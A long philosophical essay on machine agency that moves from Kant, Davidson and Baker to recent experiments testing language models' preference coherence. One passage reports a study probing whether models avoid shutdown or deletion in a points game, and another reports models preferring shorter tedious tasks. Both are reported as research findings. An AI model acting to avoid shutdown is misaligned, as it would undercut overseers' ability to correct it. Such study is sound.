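Fyfe's summary of Korsgaard's argument for morality shows what a being would gain by being able to endorse its impulses. When people choose an end, they have to regard it as worth pursuing. Korsgaard argues that the end has value only because they chose it, so they must regard their choices as giving it value. To be consistent, they must regard other people's choices the same way. Fyfe's example is Mike, a well-paid IT worker who gets a free haircut by telling a nearly bankrupt barber that he is a fireman. Mike treats what he wants as important and what the barber wants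 as an obstacle. Fyfe thinks the step from valuing one's own choices to valuing everybody's is the weakest in the argument. If it fails, a machine might be able to set itself ends and value its own choices without recognising any duty to others. If the step succeeds, we would owe such a machine the same respect that Mike owes the barber.

The dog does none of this, but it is still an agent. A machine that had something like wants and always acted on the strongest would be in the same position. Kant's account would rule out autonomy for such a machine, but not minimal agency.

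Kant's account also doesn't show that every possible machine must lack autonomy. It requires a being to act on principles that it regards as its own, and having a maker or determining causes doesn't prevent people from doing this. Some machines might meet only part of the requirement. If Nadia's system compared ways of keeping within its budget, and gave one up when she showed that it wouldn't work, it would be reasoning about means much as the poisoner does. To be autonomous, it would also need to be able to consider whether saving money was a good enough reason to lie to her.

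## Does agency require language or self-consciousness?

On Korsgaard's account, a dog that takes a sandwich without asking whether it should is still acting. Davidson, by contrast, held that acting intentionally requires beliefs and desires, and that only creatures with language have them. Baker argued in 1981 that an agent has to be able to think of itself as "I". If either was right, a machine without language or self-consciousness can't act, but then it is hard to see how a dog or a baby can either.

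### Davidson on acting with an intention

Davidson's account of acting for a reason, on which Larry went to the barber because of a desire and a belief, also covers acting with an intention. If Nadia rings the care company intending to get her father's Tuesday visit reinstated, she wants it reinstated, believes that ringing will achieve this, and rings because of that desire and belief. As Berkich explains, the desire and belief must also cause the call in the right way.

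The words "in the right way" rule out cases like Smith's. Smith boards a plane marked "London", intending to fly to London, England. The plane is going to London, Ontario, but a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. Smith's desire and belief cause him to board, and he ends up where he wanted to be, but only by luck.

Philosophers have found it very hard to say what the right way is. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, suspects that the right way is just whatever way makes the agent the source of the movement. If so, the account can't explain what an agent is, because it has to refer to an agent in the explanation.

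### From beliefs to language

This account doesn't mention language, which becomes relevant because of what Davidson thought beliefs are. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson discusses an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple without the dog seeing. The dog rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm says the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and most people watching would agree.

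Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in view. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in view, and we could ask her whether she believed both. With the dog, it is hard even to make sense of the question. Perhaps the dog just believes *of* that tree, however it thinks of it, that the cat is up there, but it must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, Davidson says, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, have leaves and need water. There is no fixed list, but without a good number of these beliefs we would have no reason to say that the dog's belief was about a tree. The same goes for desires and intentions, so all these states come "only as a matched set".

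This is a good reason to doubt that the dog thinks of the oak as we do, but not to doubt that it thinks at all. The dog may divide the world into things that cats run up and things that they don't, and have many connected expectations about both. The lack of an English word for this division is no reason to think the dog can't make it. Davidson concedes that these considerations suggest only that there "probably can't be much thought without language".

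To get from "not much" to "none", he relies on the idea of a mistake. Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that he thought a creature must have the concept of error before it can have any thoughts. When Nadia finds that her keys aren't in her coat, she realises that she believed something false. To do this she has to distinguish how things are from how she took them to be. Davidson thought that only creatures in communication with one another can make this distinction. The whole argument is then:

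1. Acting intentionally requires beliefs.
2. Having beliefs requires the concept of a belief as something that can be false.
3. Having that concept requires language.
4. So only creatures with language act intentionally.

The second premise is the hardest to accept. Suppose the cat jumps down from the maple, and the dog leaves the oak and runs after it. The dog was wrong and has corrected itself, but it need not have had any thoughts about its own beliefs, just as a baby can have a fever without having the concept of a fever. Davidson could reply that a thermostat also changes its state when the room changes, and that something has to distinguish a belief from a state like that. This is fair, but the concept of belief isn't the only candidate. Unlike the thermostat's state, which does only one thing, the dog's expectation combines with its other expectations and desires, so the dog may circle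 the oak, wait for the cat to come down, or give up when it smells its dinner.

The third premise is also open to doubt. In *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, Montminy argues that Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker must be capable of this kind of interaction with others, not that it must already have done so.

Davidson admits that we explain and sometimes predict what dogs and frogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that we have no practical alternative. But he says that somebody who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain one in the same way, and would be wrong. Davidson rejects that explanation because he knows that the people who designed and built the missile had the desire and beliefs that the observer attributes to it. The example is a good warning about machines, but it is less effective against attributing desires to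 dogs, because when a dog chases a cat, nobody else wanted the dog to catch it.

### Baker on thinking "I"

Baker's argument is shorter than Davidson's and is directly about machines:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Only something with an irreducible first-person perspective can form intentions.
3. No machine has such a perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Baker takes her account of intention from the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda. On this account, to intend to do something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it", though not necessarily in words. The "I" matters because people can think about themselves without knowing it, as Oedipus did when he ordered his people to find the killer of Laius.

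Baker also tells a story about J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire who loses his memory after kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He finds work on a sheep farm, where he reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Then he wins the state lottery, just as the newspaper reports that J. Johnson's businesses have collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is a pauper. The belief that J. Johnson is wealthy and the belief that he himself is wealthy must be different, since he can have either without the other, even though both are about the same man.

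The story also shows why intentions need the first-person perspective. If Johnson concludes that J. Johnson ought to go back to New York, he may write to the newspaper to say so, but he won't pack a bag unless he thinks "*I* ought to go back".

Baker's first reason for denying that machines have this perspective concerns programming. A program applies rules to separate items of information, but you can have any amount of third-person information about yourself without having to form a first-person belief. Oedipus knew that somebody had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. Even when people reach such conclusions, they start from other beliefs about themselves. So there seems to be no rule that could take a machine from facts about a certain computer to its first thought about itself.

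Baker also argues that when a computer prints "I", the word is only a name. If Smith complains "I have heartburn", she may actually be having a mild heart attack, but she can't be wrong about who is having it. Baker imagines a computer, Q, that answers correctly when a question calls for the third person, but answers as if it were another computer, R, whenever it has to use "I". Smith could never make that mistake. Baker adds that for a self-defrosting refrigerator, there is no difference between defrosting itself and defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself, and she thinks the same is true of a computer that scans itself.

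### Can a machine represent itself without thinking "I"?

The example of Q shows that printing the word "I" isn't enough for a first-person perspective, but it leaves open whether a machine could have one. Small children sometimes mix up "I" and "you" when they are learning to talk, but a child who asks for a drink by saying "you want juice" still knows that she is the one who is thirsty.

The refrigerator is also too simple to represent machines in general. Imagine ten identical robots in a warehouse, none of which has a record of its own number. The control room tells them all that Robot 7's battery is low. Robot 7 stores the message and, like the others, moves aside to let Robot 7 reach the charger. A minute later, its sensor detects a low battery, and it goes to the charger. The message gave it information about a robot that happened to be itself, as the newspaper did for Johnson, whereas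 the sensor gave it information it could use to look after itself. Nobody would conclude that Robot 7 is self-conscious, but it has a version of the distinction that Baker says no machine has.

Berkich makes a related reply by swapping Castañeda's account of intention for Davidson's. Nadia's intention in ringing the company includes the belief that she will get the visit back by ringing. She could be thinking "*I* will get it back by ringing", which requires self-consciousness. Or she could believe *of* a certain person, who is in fact Nadia, that this person will get it back by ringing. Berkich thinks this second kind of belief requires only that a system represent itself, which a machine might do without being conscious.

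This can't be quite enough, because Johnson has beliefs of the second kind too. He may believe of J. Johnson that he would save the company by going to New York, want the company saved, and still stay on the farm. The representation also has to be linked to what the system does, as Robot 7's sensor is linked to its wheels. But this link doesn't seem to require self-consciousness, so Berkich's reply still works against Baker once the link is added.

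Berkich also argues that Baker's standard is too high even for people. If a caveman, Thog, had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" before he climbed it, the tiger would probably eat him. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because Baker requires only that an agent be disposed to think such thoughts, and Thog could have that disposition without stopping to think one.

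On programming, Berkich replies that Baker imagines a machine that has only the information its programmer supplies, like the toy car with its notched discs. In *Baker's Argument*, his teaching notes at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he adds that the question is whether a first-person perspective can result from a series of small, precise steps, not whether a programmer could write one. He says nobody has any idea, and that there is at least a presumption that it can't, since the question is part of the apparently intractable problem of machine consciousness.

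The case of Oedipus doesn't support that presumption. It shows that people can't always work out facts about themselves from facts about a person who happens to be them. But babies don't acquire their point of view by working anything out, and neither does Robot 7. Even Baker denies that we get our first-person perspective by following rules. Since we have it anyway, the fact that no list of rules includes it doesn't prove that a machine couldn't come to have it. Baker accepts that we might conceivably be justified one day in attributing a first-person perspective to a machine, though she thinks nobody could say in advance what evidence would be enough.

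### Baker's second thoughts

Baker later distinguished two kinds of first-person perspective. A *robust* perspective is the ability to think of yourself as yourself, which Johnson uses when he thinks "I'm rich". A *rudimentary* perspective requires no self-concept. Baker's example is a dog that buries a bone and later digs it up. Its reasoning goes roughly: "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." The dog doesn't have to represent who wants the bone or who should dig, because it is automatically at the centre of its own world.

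She also came to distinguish minimal, rational and moral agency, and credited infants and adult animals with the minimal kind. In 1981 she had accepted that dogs do things intentionally in a sense, but said that neither they nor chimpanzees could have the thoughts required for "full-fledged agency". On her later view, minimal agents don't need the perspective she had denied to machines. So even if no machine can have a robust perspective, her original argument shows only that machines lack the higher kinds of agency.

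Berkich complains that she doesn't explain how an infant with a rudimentary perspective grows into a person with a robust one. Children ordinarily do this, but nobody knows exactly how, and until we do, we can't be confident that a machine never could.

### Spiders, bees and cats

Other philosophers start with animals. In 1978, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a spider can be active or passive with respect to its own movements. When it walks across a table, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case, it directs its legs to get from one place to another. If a gust of wind blows it across, its legs move but it isn't walking. As quoted in the lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, Frankfurt says this is the same contrast as the one between what a person does and what merely happens to her. So we can't explain it by appealing to "distinctive higher faculties", or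 to any concept that doesn't apply to spiders.

*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises the question of whether we can be sure that spiders don't have intentions. Neither answer helps Davidson or Baker much. If spiders have no intentions, it is possible to act without them, and if they do, intentions require neither language nor the thought "I". Davidson could reply that the spider's walk isn't *intentional* action, but then his argument leaves open whether a machine could act as a spider does.

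The philosopher Tyler Burge's primitive agency is less demanding than minimal agency because it requires neither reasons nor a mind. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* quotes a passage in which Burge describes primitive action as coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central capacities and not just from one of its parts. Kicking a ball is something you do as a whole organism, whereas only a part of you responds when a doctor taps your knee and your leg kicks. Burge thinks that even some single-celled organisms perform primitive actions.

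O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, looks for a category between a bee and a responsible adult. She imagines a bee that senses nectar behind a barrier and keeps trying to fly to it, no matter how much evidence it gets that it can't get there. An intentional agent, she suggests, should be able to deal with obstacles more flexibly. To do this, it needs to revise its information, have something like desires, and be partly independent of the desires that biology or a designer gave it.

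O'Brien describes a cat that seems to qualify as an agent. It is stalking a pigeon when it sees a large dog approaching, so it retreats to lie in the sun and watches for the dog to leave. O'Brien compares the cat with a hungry child who reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, and decides that taking it would be wrong because the apple is her friend's. The child recognises a reason and chooses between options, which the cat, as O'Brien imagines it, can't do. But she thinks we can still count both as intentional agents and treat the child's abilities as the mark of a special kind. This distinction is close to the one between minimal and rational agency.

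Fred Dretske's view that inner states can acquire meaning through learning suggests learning as another possible criterion for agency. A young bird that has eaten a foul-tasting caterpillar may avoid others that look like it. Its inner state now makes it turn away because of what that state indicates about caterpillars, not because of an innate aversion. Many animals can learn this way without language. But some machines also learn, so requiring learning alone wouldn't exclude all machines.

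### Too strict or too loose

The table compares these conditions.

| To be an agent, something must... | Is a cat an agent? | Is a one-year-old? | Is any machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| have language and the concept of a belief (Davidson) | No | No | Possibly |
| be able to think "I shall do this" (Baker in 1981) | No | Apparently not | No, according to Baker |
| have a rudimentary point of view (Baker's later view of minimal agency) | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
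| revise its information, deal with obstacles and have something like desires (based on O'Brien) | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| coordinate its behaviour as a whole (based on Burge) | Yes | Yes | Probably, unless it has to be an organism |

Anyone who wants to show that machines can't act therefore faces a dilemma. A condition strict enough to exclude every machine seems to exclude cats and babies too, but loosening it to include them may also let in some machines.

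One response is to accept that cats and babies don't act. Davidson was willing to say that animals don't think, though he added that this gave us no reason to be less kind to them. But when a one-year-old crawls across a room to get a ball, goes round a chair in her way and cries when her brother gets there first, that is as clear a case of pursuing a goal as we are likely to find. If a theory of action implies that she isn't acting, the theory is probably wrong. Wong calls it "chauvinistic" to turn the conditions for healthy adult agency into conditions for all agency.

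Another response is to keep the strict condition but apply it only to rational agency. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma says that dogs and people are both agents, but only people are rational agents because only they can deliberate on reasons. This is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that machines can't act at all.

### Are animals agents for biological reasons?

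The best way out of the dilemma is to say that cats and babies are agents because of some feature of living things that machines lack. Language and self-consciousness then no longer matter to minimal agency, and a machine that can talk may still lack the feature that makes a cat an agent.

Wong describes a family of theories of this kind that derive from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. On these theories, a living thing constantly maintains itself, and it has goals of its own because reaching them helps it stay alive. If the cat catches nothing and finds no other food, it starves. If a Mars rover fails to cross a crater, the scientists are disappointed, but the rover isn't worse off in any way that obviously matters to it. These theories explain why the cat's goals are its own without requiring it to think about them.

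But being alive can't be sufficient for minimal agency. As Himma says, a tree grows leaves, but that isn't an act. The cat differs from the tree because it perceives the bird, wants it and directs its own movements. If a machine could do all this, a defender of the biological view would have to explain why it also needed a metabolism. The most promising explanation is that nothing can really want anything unless things can go well or badly for it. That may be true, but plenty of wants have nothing to do with staying alive. A hunger striker's refusal to eat is as much his own as anyone else's desire to eat. The defender could reply that only a creature that first had needs could come to want such a thing. But then whether a want is someone's own depends on its history, and it isn't clear why a history of hunger should make it so when other histories don't.

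The biological view also doesn't exclude every possible machine. Engineers might build a robot that has to find its own fuel and replace its worn parts or fall apart permanently. Wong notes that we can restate the principles behind these theories abstractly enough to cover life-like systems as well as living ones. The laboratory copy of Nadia is alive, even though somebody made her.

Steward gives a different biological account. She thinks an agent has a *two-way power*, the power either to do something or not to do it. A cat that spots a mouse may be unable to stop itself from stalking it, but it can still go left or right round a bush, creep faster or slower, and pause or keep going. In her view, no earlier event settles these details, and the cat settles them by moving. She thinks we can understand vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and computers entirely in terms of earlier events that determine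 what they do, but we can't understand animals that way. On her view, therefore, determinism would rule out agency in cats as well as in people.

Steward's account has the advantage of not requiring agents to think much. She points out that people pace, jiggle their feet and fiddle with pens without any belief or desire that obviously explains it, and that these still seem to be things they do. But on her account, whether cats are agents depends on whether determinism is true, and few people would expect to have to settle that before deciding whether a cat is chasing a mouse.

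It is also unclear that only animals could have a two-way power. O'Brien imagines a computer whose designer has given it a desire-like state. In certain circumstances, there is an 80% chance that something in the computer suppresses this state and a 20% chance that the state moves the computer to act. Neither the designer nor the computer's surroundings settle which will happen. Steward could say that the computer doesn't settle it either, because it is only a place where chance events occur, and O'Brien also doubts whether the computer itself is in control. But Steward would then need to explain why the cat isn't just a place where chance events occur in nerve cells, which she admits is not easy.

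Part of her case is that human beings start to treat animate and inanimate things very differently by about three months of age. She thinks we should presume that such a deep and useful habit tracks a real difference unless someone proves otherwise. But the habit sometimes misleads us. Wong mentions a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people readily attributed agency to moving flat geometric shapes. Our tendency to see cats as agents and lawn mowers as mechanisms is some evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference is life or something that a machine might also have.

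### What if a machine speaks fluently?

Davidson did not intend his condition to exclude machines, and he saw no reason in principle why an artefact couldn't think, intend and act. Its materials and origins didn't matter to him. He wrote that discovering Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. A system that uses language fluently might therefore seem to meet Davidson's condition, even though a cat does not.

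Davidson thought that fluency alone was not enough, partly because beliefs depend on one another. A computer can tell you that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings. He says the computer doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He also says that a chess computer doesn't literally play chess. To play, it would have to want to win or at least understand winning, and for that it would need to know about rules, games and doing things for their own sake. He was writing in 1990, about computers that did one thing well. A chatbot that can explain flights, Turin and the point of games doesn't have such an obvious gap, though we may still doubt that its explanations express beliefs.

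A more serious problem is whether the machine's words mean anything. In the Turing test, the interrogator sees only what the machine writes. Davidson thinks this text may show that the machine gets its sentences and the relations between them right, but not that it connects the word "dog" with dogs. A programmer may have made that connection and then given the machine only rules for combining words, in which case only the programmer means something by them. To find out, the interrogator would have to see the machine and watch how it responds to things they can both observe.

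Even this would not settle the matter immediately, because Davidson thinks meaning also depends on the past. He imagines a man who says "That's a dog" whenever he sees a dog, but who learned the word from *cogs*, which look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs. By "dog" he means a cog, so he is wrong when he applies the word to a dog. Davidson infers that a computer that has never encountered a dog, and has no memory of dogs, can't mean dog by "dog", even if a camera and a program make it say the word at the right moments.

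It isn't obvious how this applies to a machine that has learned its words from human writing. Davidson says that nobody can think about squid unless the thought "somehow traces back causally" to squid. A language model's use of the word does trace back to squid, through the people who saw them and wrote about them. Many of us know about squid in the same indirect way. But someone who has only read about squid has at least seen fish and been in water. If a machine has only dealt with text, *all* its words are connected to the world through other people's experience. Davidson would probably have called this too indirect, since he thought understanding a language requires many connections between one's words and one's own experiences.

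But Davidson's emphasis on history has a strange consequence. He imagines that lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy seems to recognise his friends and answers their questions in what sounds like English. Davidson concludes that it has no thoughts, because it hasn't learned anything from the world. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to doubt that a machine must have the right history before it can mean anything.

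A machine could acquire such a history. Suppose a robot learns to talk while moving around a house with a family. It learns the word "dog" from the family's dog, and when it calls a fox a dog, the children correct it and it says that it was wrong. The robot would have much of what Davidson asks for, including the practice of comparing its own view of things with other people's. If it met his condition, then on his view it could act intentionally, although the family's dog still could not.

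## Do current AI systems meet the rationality conditions for agency?

Researchers have run many experiments on existing language models, and three of the conditions that philosophers place on agency are definite enough to test this way. A system has *coherent preferences* if its choices fit together, so that what it picks in one case is a guide to what it will pick in similar ones. It is *reasons-responsive* if it can recognise reasons and acts differently when the reasons are different. It is *best explained by the intentional stance* if crediting it with beliefs, desires and some rationality explains its behaviour better than an account of its mechanism would.

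A system might pass tests like these without being an agent. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) distinguish agents from systems that only have some agent-like qualities. They say it is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, though not whether it sheds hair, whereas nothing is up to an electric door. So for each test, we have to ask whether language models pass it and whether a more complicated electric door could pass it too.

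### Paying to go round in circles

The usual test of coherence is *transitivity*. Someone's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Suppose Nadia's scheduling system prefers Ann to Ben as her father's Tuesday carer, Ben to Carol, and Carol to Ann. It has booked Ann, and it will pay £1 for any change it prefers.

1. The care agency offers Carol in place of Ann. The system prefers Carol, so it pays £1 and swaps.
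2. The agency offers Ben in place of Carol. The system prefers Ben, so it pays another £1.
3. The agency offers Ann in place of Ben. The system prefers Ann, so it pays a third £1.

The system has now lost £3 and has the carer it started with. It would make the same swaps again, because it ranks each new carer above the last. There is no carer it wants most, so these choices don't serve any stable want. Transitivity matters for agency because an agent acts to get what it wants.

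A few circular preferences like this don't prove that something isn't an agent. A toddler may want the red cup until she has it, then the blue one, then the green one, then the red one again. Each time, she still wants a particular cup and knows how to get it.

Perfect transitivity doesn't prove that something is an agent either. A program that chooses Tuesday's visitor by alphabetical order would pick Ann over Ben, Ben over Carol, and Ann over Carol. Nobody could drain its account by offering it a series of swaps, but it doesn't want Ann to come.

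### Do language models have coherent preferences?

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and concluded that the more capable models had more coherent preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making the outcomes slightly better or worse. Suppose a model prefers a village getting a clinic to a city getting a park, and prefers a clinic with a night doctor to one without. It should then prefer the clinic with the night doctor to the park. If it picks the park, its preferences are circular, like those of Nadia's system.

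Ajayi and colleagues prepared 100 "ladders", each containing seven versions of an outcome ranked from worst to best. The models compared every version 20 times with each of 30 other outcomes. A model passed for a given ladder and outcome if it never chose a better version over that outcome less often than a worse one. Across 16 models and settings, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and the best was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. The models seemed to understand the ladders, because when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

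In the GPT-5.4 family, letting a model reason before it answered helped more than making it bigger.

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, the largest | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help every model, though. It lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5, a model from another company, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

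These figures probably make the models look less coherent than they are. One changed choice out of 20 is enough to fail a comparison, even if the model's choices otherwise rise steadily with the quality of the outcome. The model with the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, followed a steadily rising pattern more closely than almost any other. But the test is lenient in one respect, because a model that always chose the park, however good the clinic became, would pass. Ajayi and colleagues describe the choices of Claude Opus 4.6 as notably flat, so it may have passed some comparisons this way. A coherent chooser can prefer parks to any clinic, but then we learn little from its choices about how it weighs one thing against another.

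### Preferences that depend on the wording

A more worrying possibility is that the models respond to a question's wording rather than its meaning. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck 2025) describes an earlier experiment that offered models points in a game in exchange for stipulated pain. Some models treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely". A person who made this mistake would have misread the question rather than shown a strange preference about pain.

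The order of the options also affects what models choose. Some pick the first option, or the second, far more often than chance. A model that always picks the first will make many circular choices, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, depending on how the pairs are ordered. These choices don't show that its desires about the options are confused, because it may have no desires about them.

Carelessness of this kind can't explain all the circles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether each model had a single ranking and made random slips. If it did, its choices would follow a rule under which, for example, a model that chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model tested broke this rule more often than random slips around one ranking could explain, even after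 the researchers controlled for other causes.

The title suggests a different explanation, which is that a model switches between several rankings. Suppose Nadia's system has three, and uses each a third of the time:

- Ann, then Ben, then Carol
- Ben, then Carol, then Ann
- Carol, then Ann, then Ben

Each ranking is transitive, but the system will choose Ann over Ben, Ben over Carol, and Carol over Ann, each two-thirds of the time, so its overall choices form a cycle. A committee of three sensible people who vote honestly can produce the same cycle. If a language model works like this, its incoherence may show that we were wrong to look for a single chooser, but it doesn't show that the model has no preferences.

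Similar problems arise when models make moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and Stober (2026) gave language models short stories in which every option violated some moral value. They compared the models' choices with three accounts of how a chooser with a stable ranking might behave. In most sets of stories, the ranking was weak or unstable. They conclude that researchers should check whether a model's moral choices have any structure before asking whether they agree with ours.

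Human choices also shift with the wording and order of questions, and people are inconsistent about religion and personal freedom, the subjects on which the models in Ajayi's study did worst. None of these studies shows that people would do much better on the same tests. The results are therefore good evidence that current models fall short of ideal coherence, but much weaker evidence that they are less coherent than people.

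### Making a model do what it chose

In most of these experiments, the models only had to say what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. In one experiment, for example, a model chose between sorting 20 words alphabetically and sorting 40, or between writing 20 crossword clues and 40. The models generally chose the shorter task more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of text.

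In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most were questions people had posted on Quora. The researchers had based some of the others on what models write when they can choose any topic, which is mostly contemplative essays on subjects like memory and silence. Nearly every model preferred the questions based on these essays to all the others, including requests to fix something or recommend a product.

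Wang and colleagues also counted circular preferences and found fewer of them in more capable models. The correlation between capability and the number of circles was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When they left out models that strongly favoured one position on the page, the correlation was still −0.60 for these questions, but it shrank to −0.25 for a set of professional tasks, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for judging whether somebody could exploit the system, but less so for judging whether the system wants anything.

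The results on tedium are more informative about agency than the count of circles. The alphabetical program is coherent, but its choices have nothing in common except spelling. "It avoids tedious work" describes the model's choices about temperatures, Roman numerals and word lists, and also predicts how it will respond to the next tedious task. The intentional stance supplies explanations of this kind. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only for a stable disposition to choose, and warn that the models may be responding to something else that tedious tasks share.

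Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models have preferences about their own fate. They told eight models to maximise their points in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 earned the most points but also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or deletion, with a severity between 0 and 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned the model some free time. If a model cared about shutdown, it should have chosen 3 less often as the shutdown became more severe. They repeated each prompt 50 times and found a meaningfully coherent pattern in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and version. They found no sign of a trade-off in 26 of the combinations.

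The models' choices in the number game have been taken to show that current systems lack unified preferences. But the instructions told the models to maximise points, and a model that chose 3 every time was doing that. It may have had no desire to avoid being shut down, or it may have noticed that nobody was really going to shut it down over a number game. Neither would make it incoherent. The stronger evidence comes from cases where a model's choices changed abruptly and unpredictably as the penalty increased, because no sensible attitude to the penalty would explain that.

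### Dennett's criterion

Suppose that Nadia can predict the system's decisions week after week by assuming that it wants to stay within budget and believes that Tuesday visits cost the most. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's view that if we can "usefully and voluminously" predict something by crediting it with beliefs and desires, then it counts as having them, because that is what having them means. On this view, if Nadia's predictions work well enough, the system has that desire and that belief, and nothing further has to be true of it.

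List thinks this makes agency depend too much on whoever is doing the predicting. He keeps Dennett's test, but for him, the fact that we can best explain a system by treating it as an agent is only *evidence* that it is one. A driving licence is similarly evidence that someone can drive, but she would still be able to drive without it.

List then applies this test to free will. He thinks that a system has free will if it meets three conditions.

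A system has *intentional agency* if it pursues goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires. List thinks many AI systems qualify, because we would miss much of what they do if we described only their low-level computations. He cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that a language model may form beliefs because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict text. He also mentions a study that found units inside language models that encode where places are and when events happened.

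*Alternative possibilities* means that the system could take more than one course of action. List argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe something, so a computer can have alternatives even though its present electrical state settles what it does next. Given the exact state of every circuit, Nadia's system can only cancel the visit. But if we say only that it wants to save money and knows what Tuesday costs, it could either cancel the visit or shorten it. List thinks that the same is true of people, and that the second level of description is the one that matters for choice.

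*Causal control* means the system's beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. List's example is raising his arm to vote in a committee. If he hadn't intended to vote yes, his arm would have stayed down, and if he had formed the same intention in slightly different circumstances, it would still have gone up. So his intention explains the movement better than the exact pattern of brain activity does, because many other patterns would also have raised his arm.

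This is a modest sort of free will. List thinks that great apes probably have it and that it doesn't require consciousness. He also thinks it isn't enough for moral responsibility, which requires the capacity to think morally as well. A system that met all three conditions would have at least minimal agency, and some such systems might have rational agency. List doesn't say whether any existing system meets them.

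### Thermostats, chess programs and cats

List doesn't want to credit thermostats or chess programs with free will, even though we could say that a thermostat turns on the heating because it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18. He therefore requires the intentional explanation to be *clearly better* than the alternatives. We can explain a thermostat without mentioning desires, and we can describe a chess program as a rule that takes each board position to the next. If an AI system is too complex for any non-intentional explanation to be practical, the intentional explanation is clearly better.

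The chess program is harder to exclude than List suggests. He admits in a footnote that the program's rule may just be its goal in other words, since the simplest way to state the rule may be "make the move that scores highest". Someone playing a good chess program can't work through its calculations, and does much better by asking which move would win.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe an even simpler system. They take from Davidson the idea that an agent's actions must rest on beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and be explainable in terms of them. They then model an agent in a T-shaped maze, where one arm leads to cheese and the other to a shock. The agent can go left, go right, or check a cue first. One set of numbers represents where it takes itself to be, and another represents how much it prefers cheese to shocks. It meets all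 three requirements by construction, but it consists of only a few tables of probabilities. If it is an agent, then very simple systems can be agents.

It would be odd if a system stopped being an agent as soon as somebody understood it, even though List could say that we don't need the intentional stance here because we can follow the arithmetic. If neuroscientists could one day explain a hunting cat's every movement nerve cell by nerve cell, the cat would still want the bird. List's realism allows him to accept this, because he treats the need for an intentional explanation only as evidence of agency. If so, language models aren't shown to be agents just because they are too complicated for us to explain in any other way. Hurricanes are also too complicated to explain molecule by molecule, but attributing desires to them doesn't help us explain them. The case for a system's agency is stronger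 the more of its behaviour we can explain by attributing beliefs and desires to it, especially in situations that nobody planned for.

### An agent that plans a party

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI systems already have beliefs and desires. Their claim is about *language agents*, not language models alone. A language agent combines a language model with files that record the system's observations, goals and plans.

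Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. It adds what it sees to its memory, draws conclusions from the memories that seem most important, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise in response to events. One inhabitant, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everybody it met around town, asked what they wanted to do there, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

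Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main philosophical theories of belief and desire and conclude that this inhabitant passes most of them.

- *Dispositionalists* think that to want a party is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if your beliefs were true. The inhabitant acted in just this way.
- *Interpretationists*, among whom they count Dennett and Davidson, think that to want a party is to behave in a way that makes sense if you want one. Without that desire, it would be hard to say what all the conversations had in common.
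- *Representationalists* think that a desire is a state that represents something and has the right effects on behaviour. The inhabitant's memory contains English sentences about what it wants, and these sentences cause it to act.

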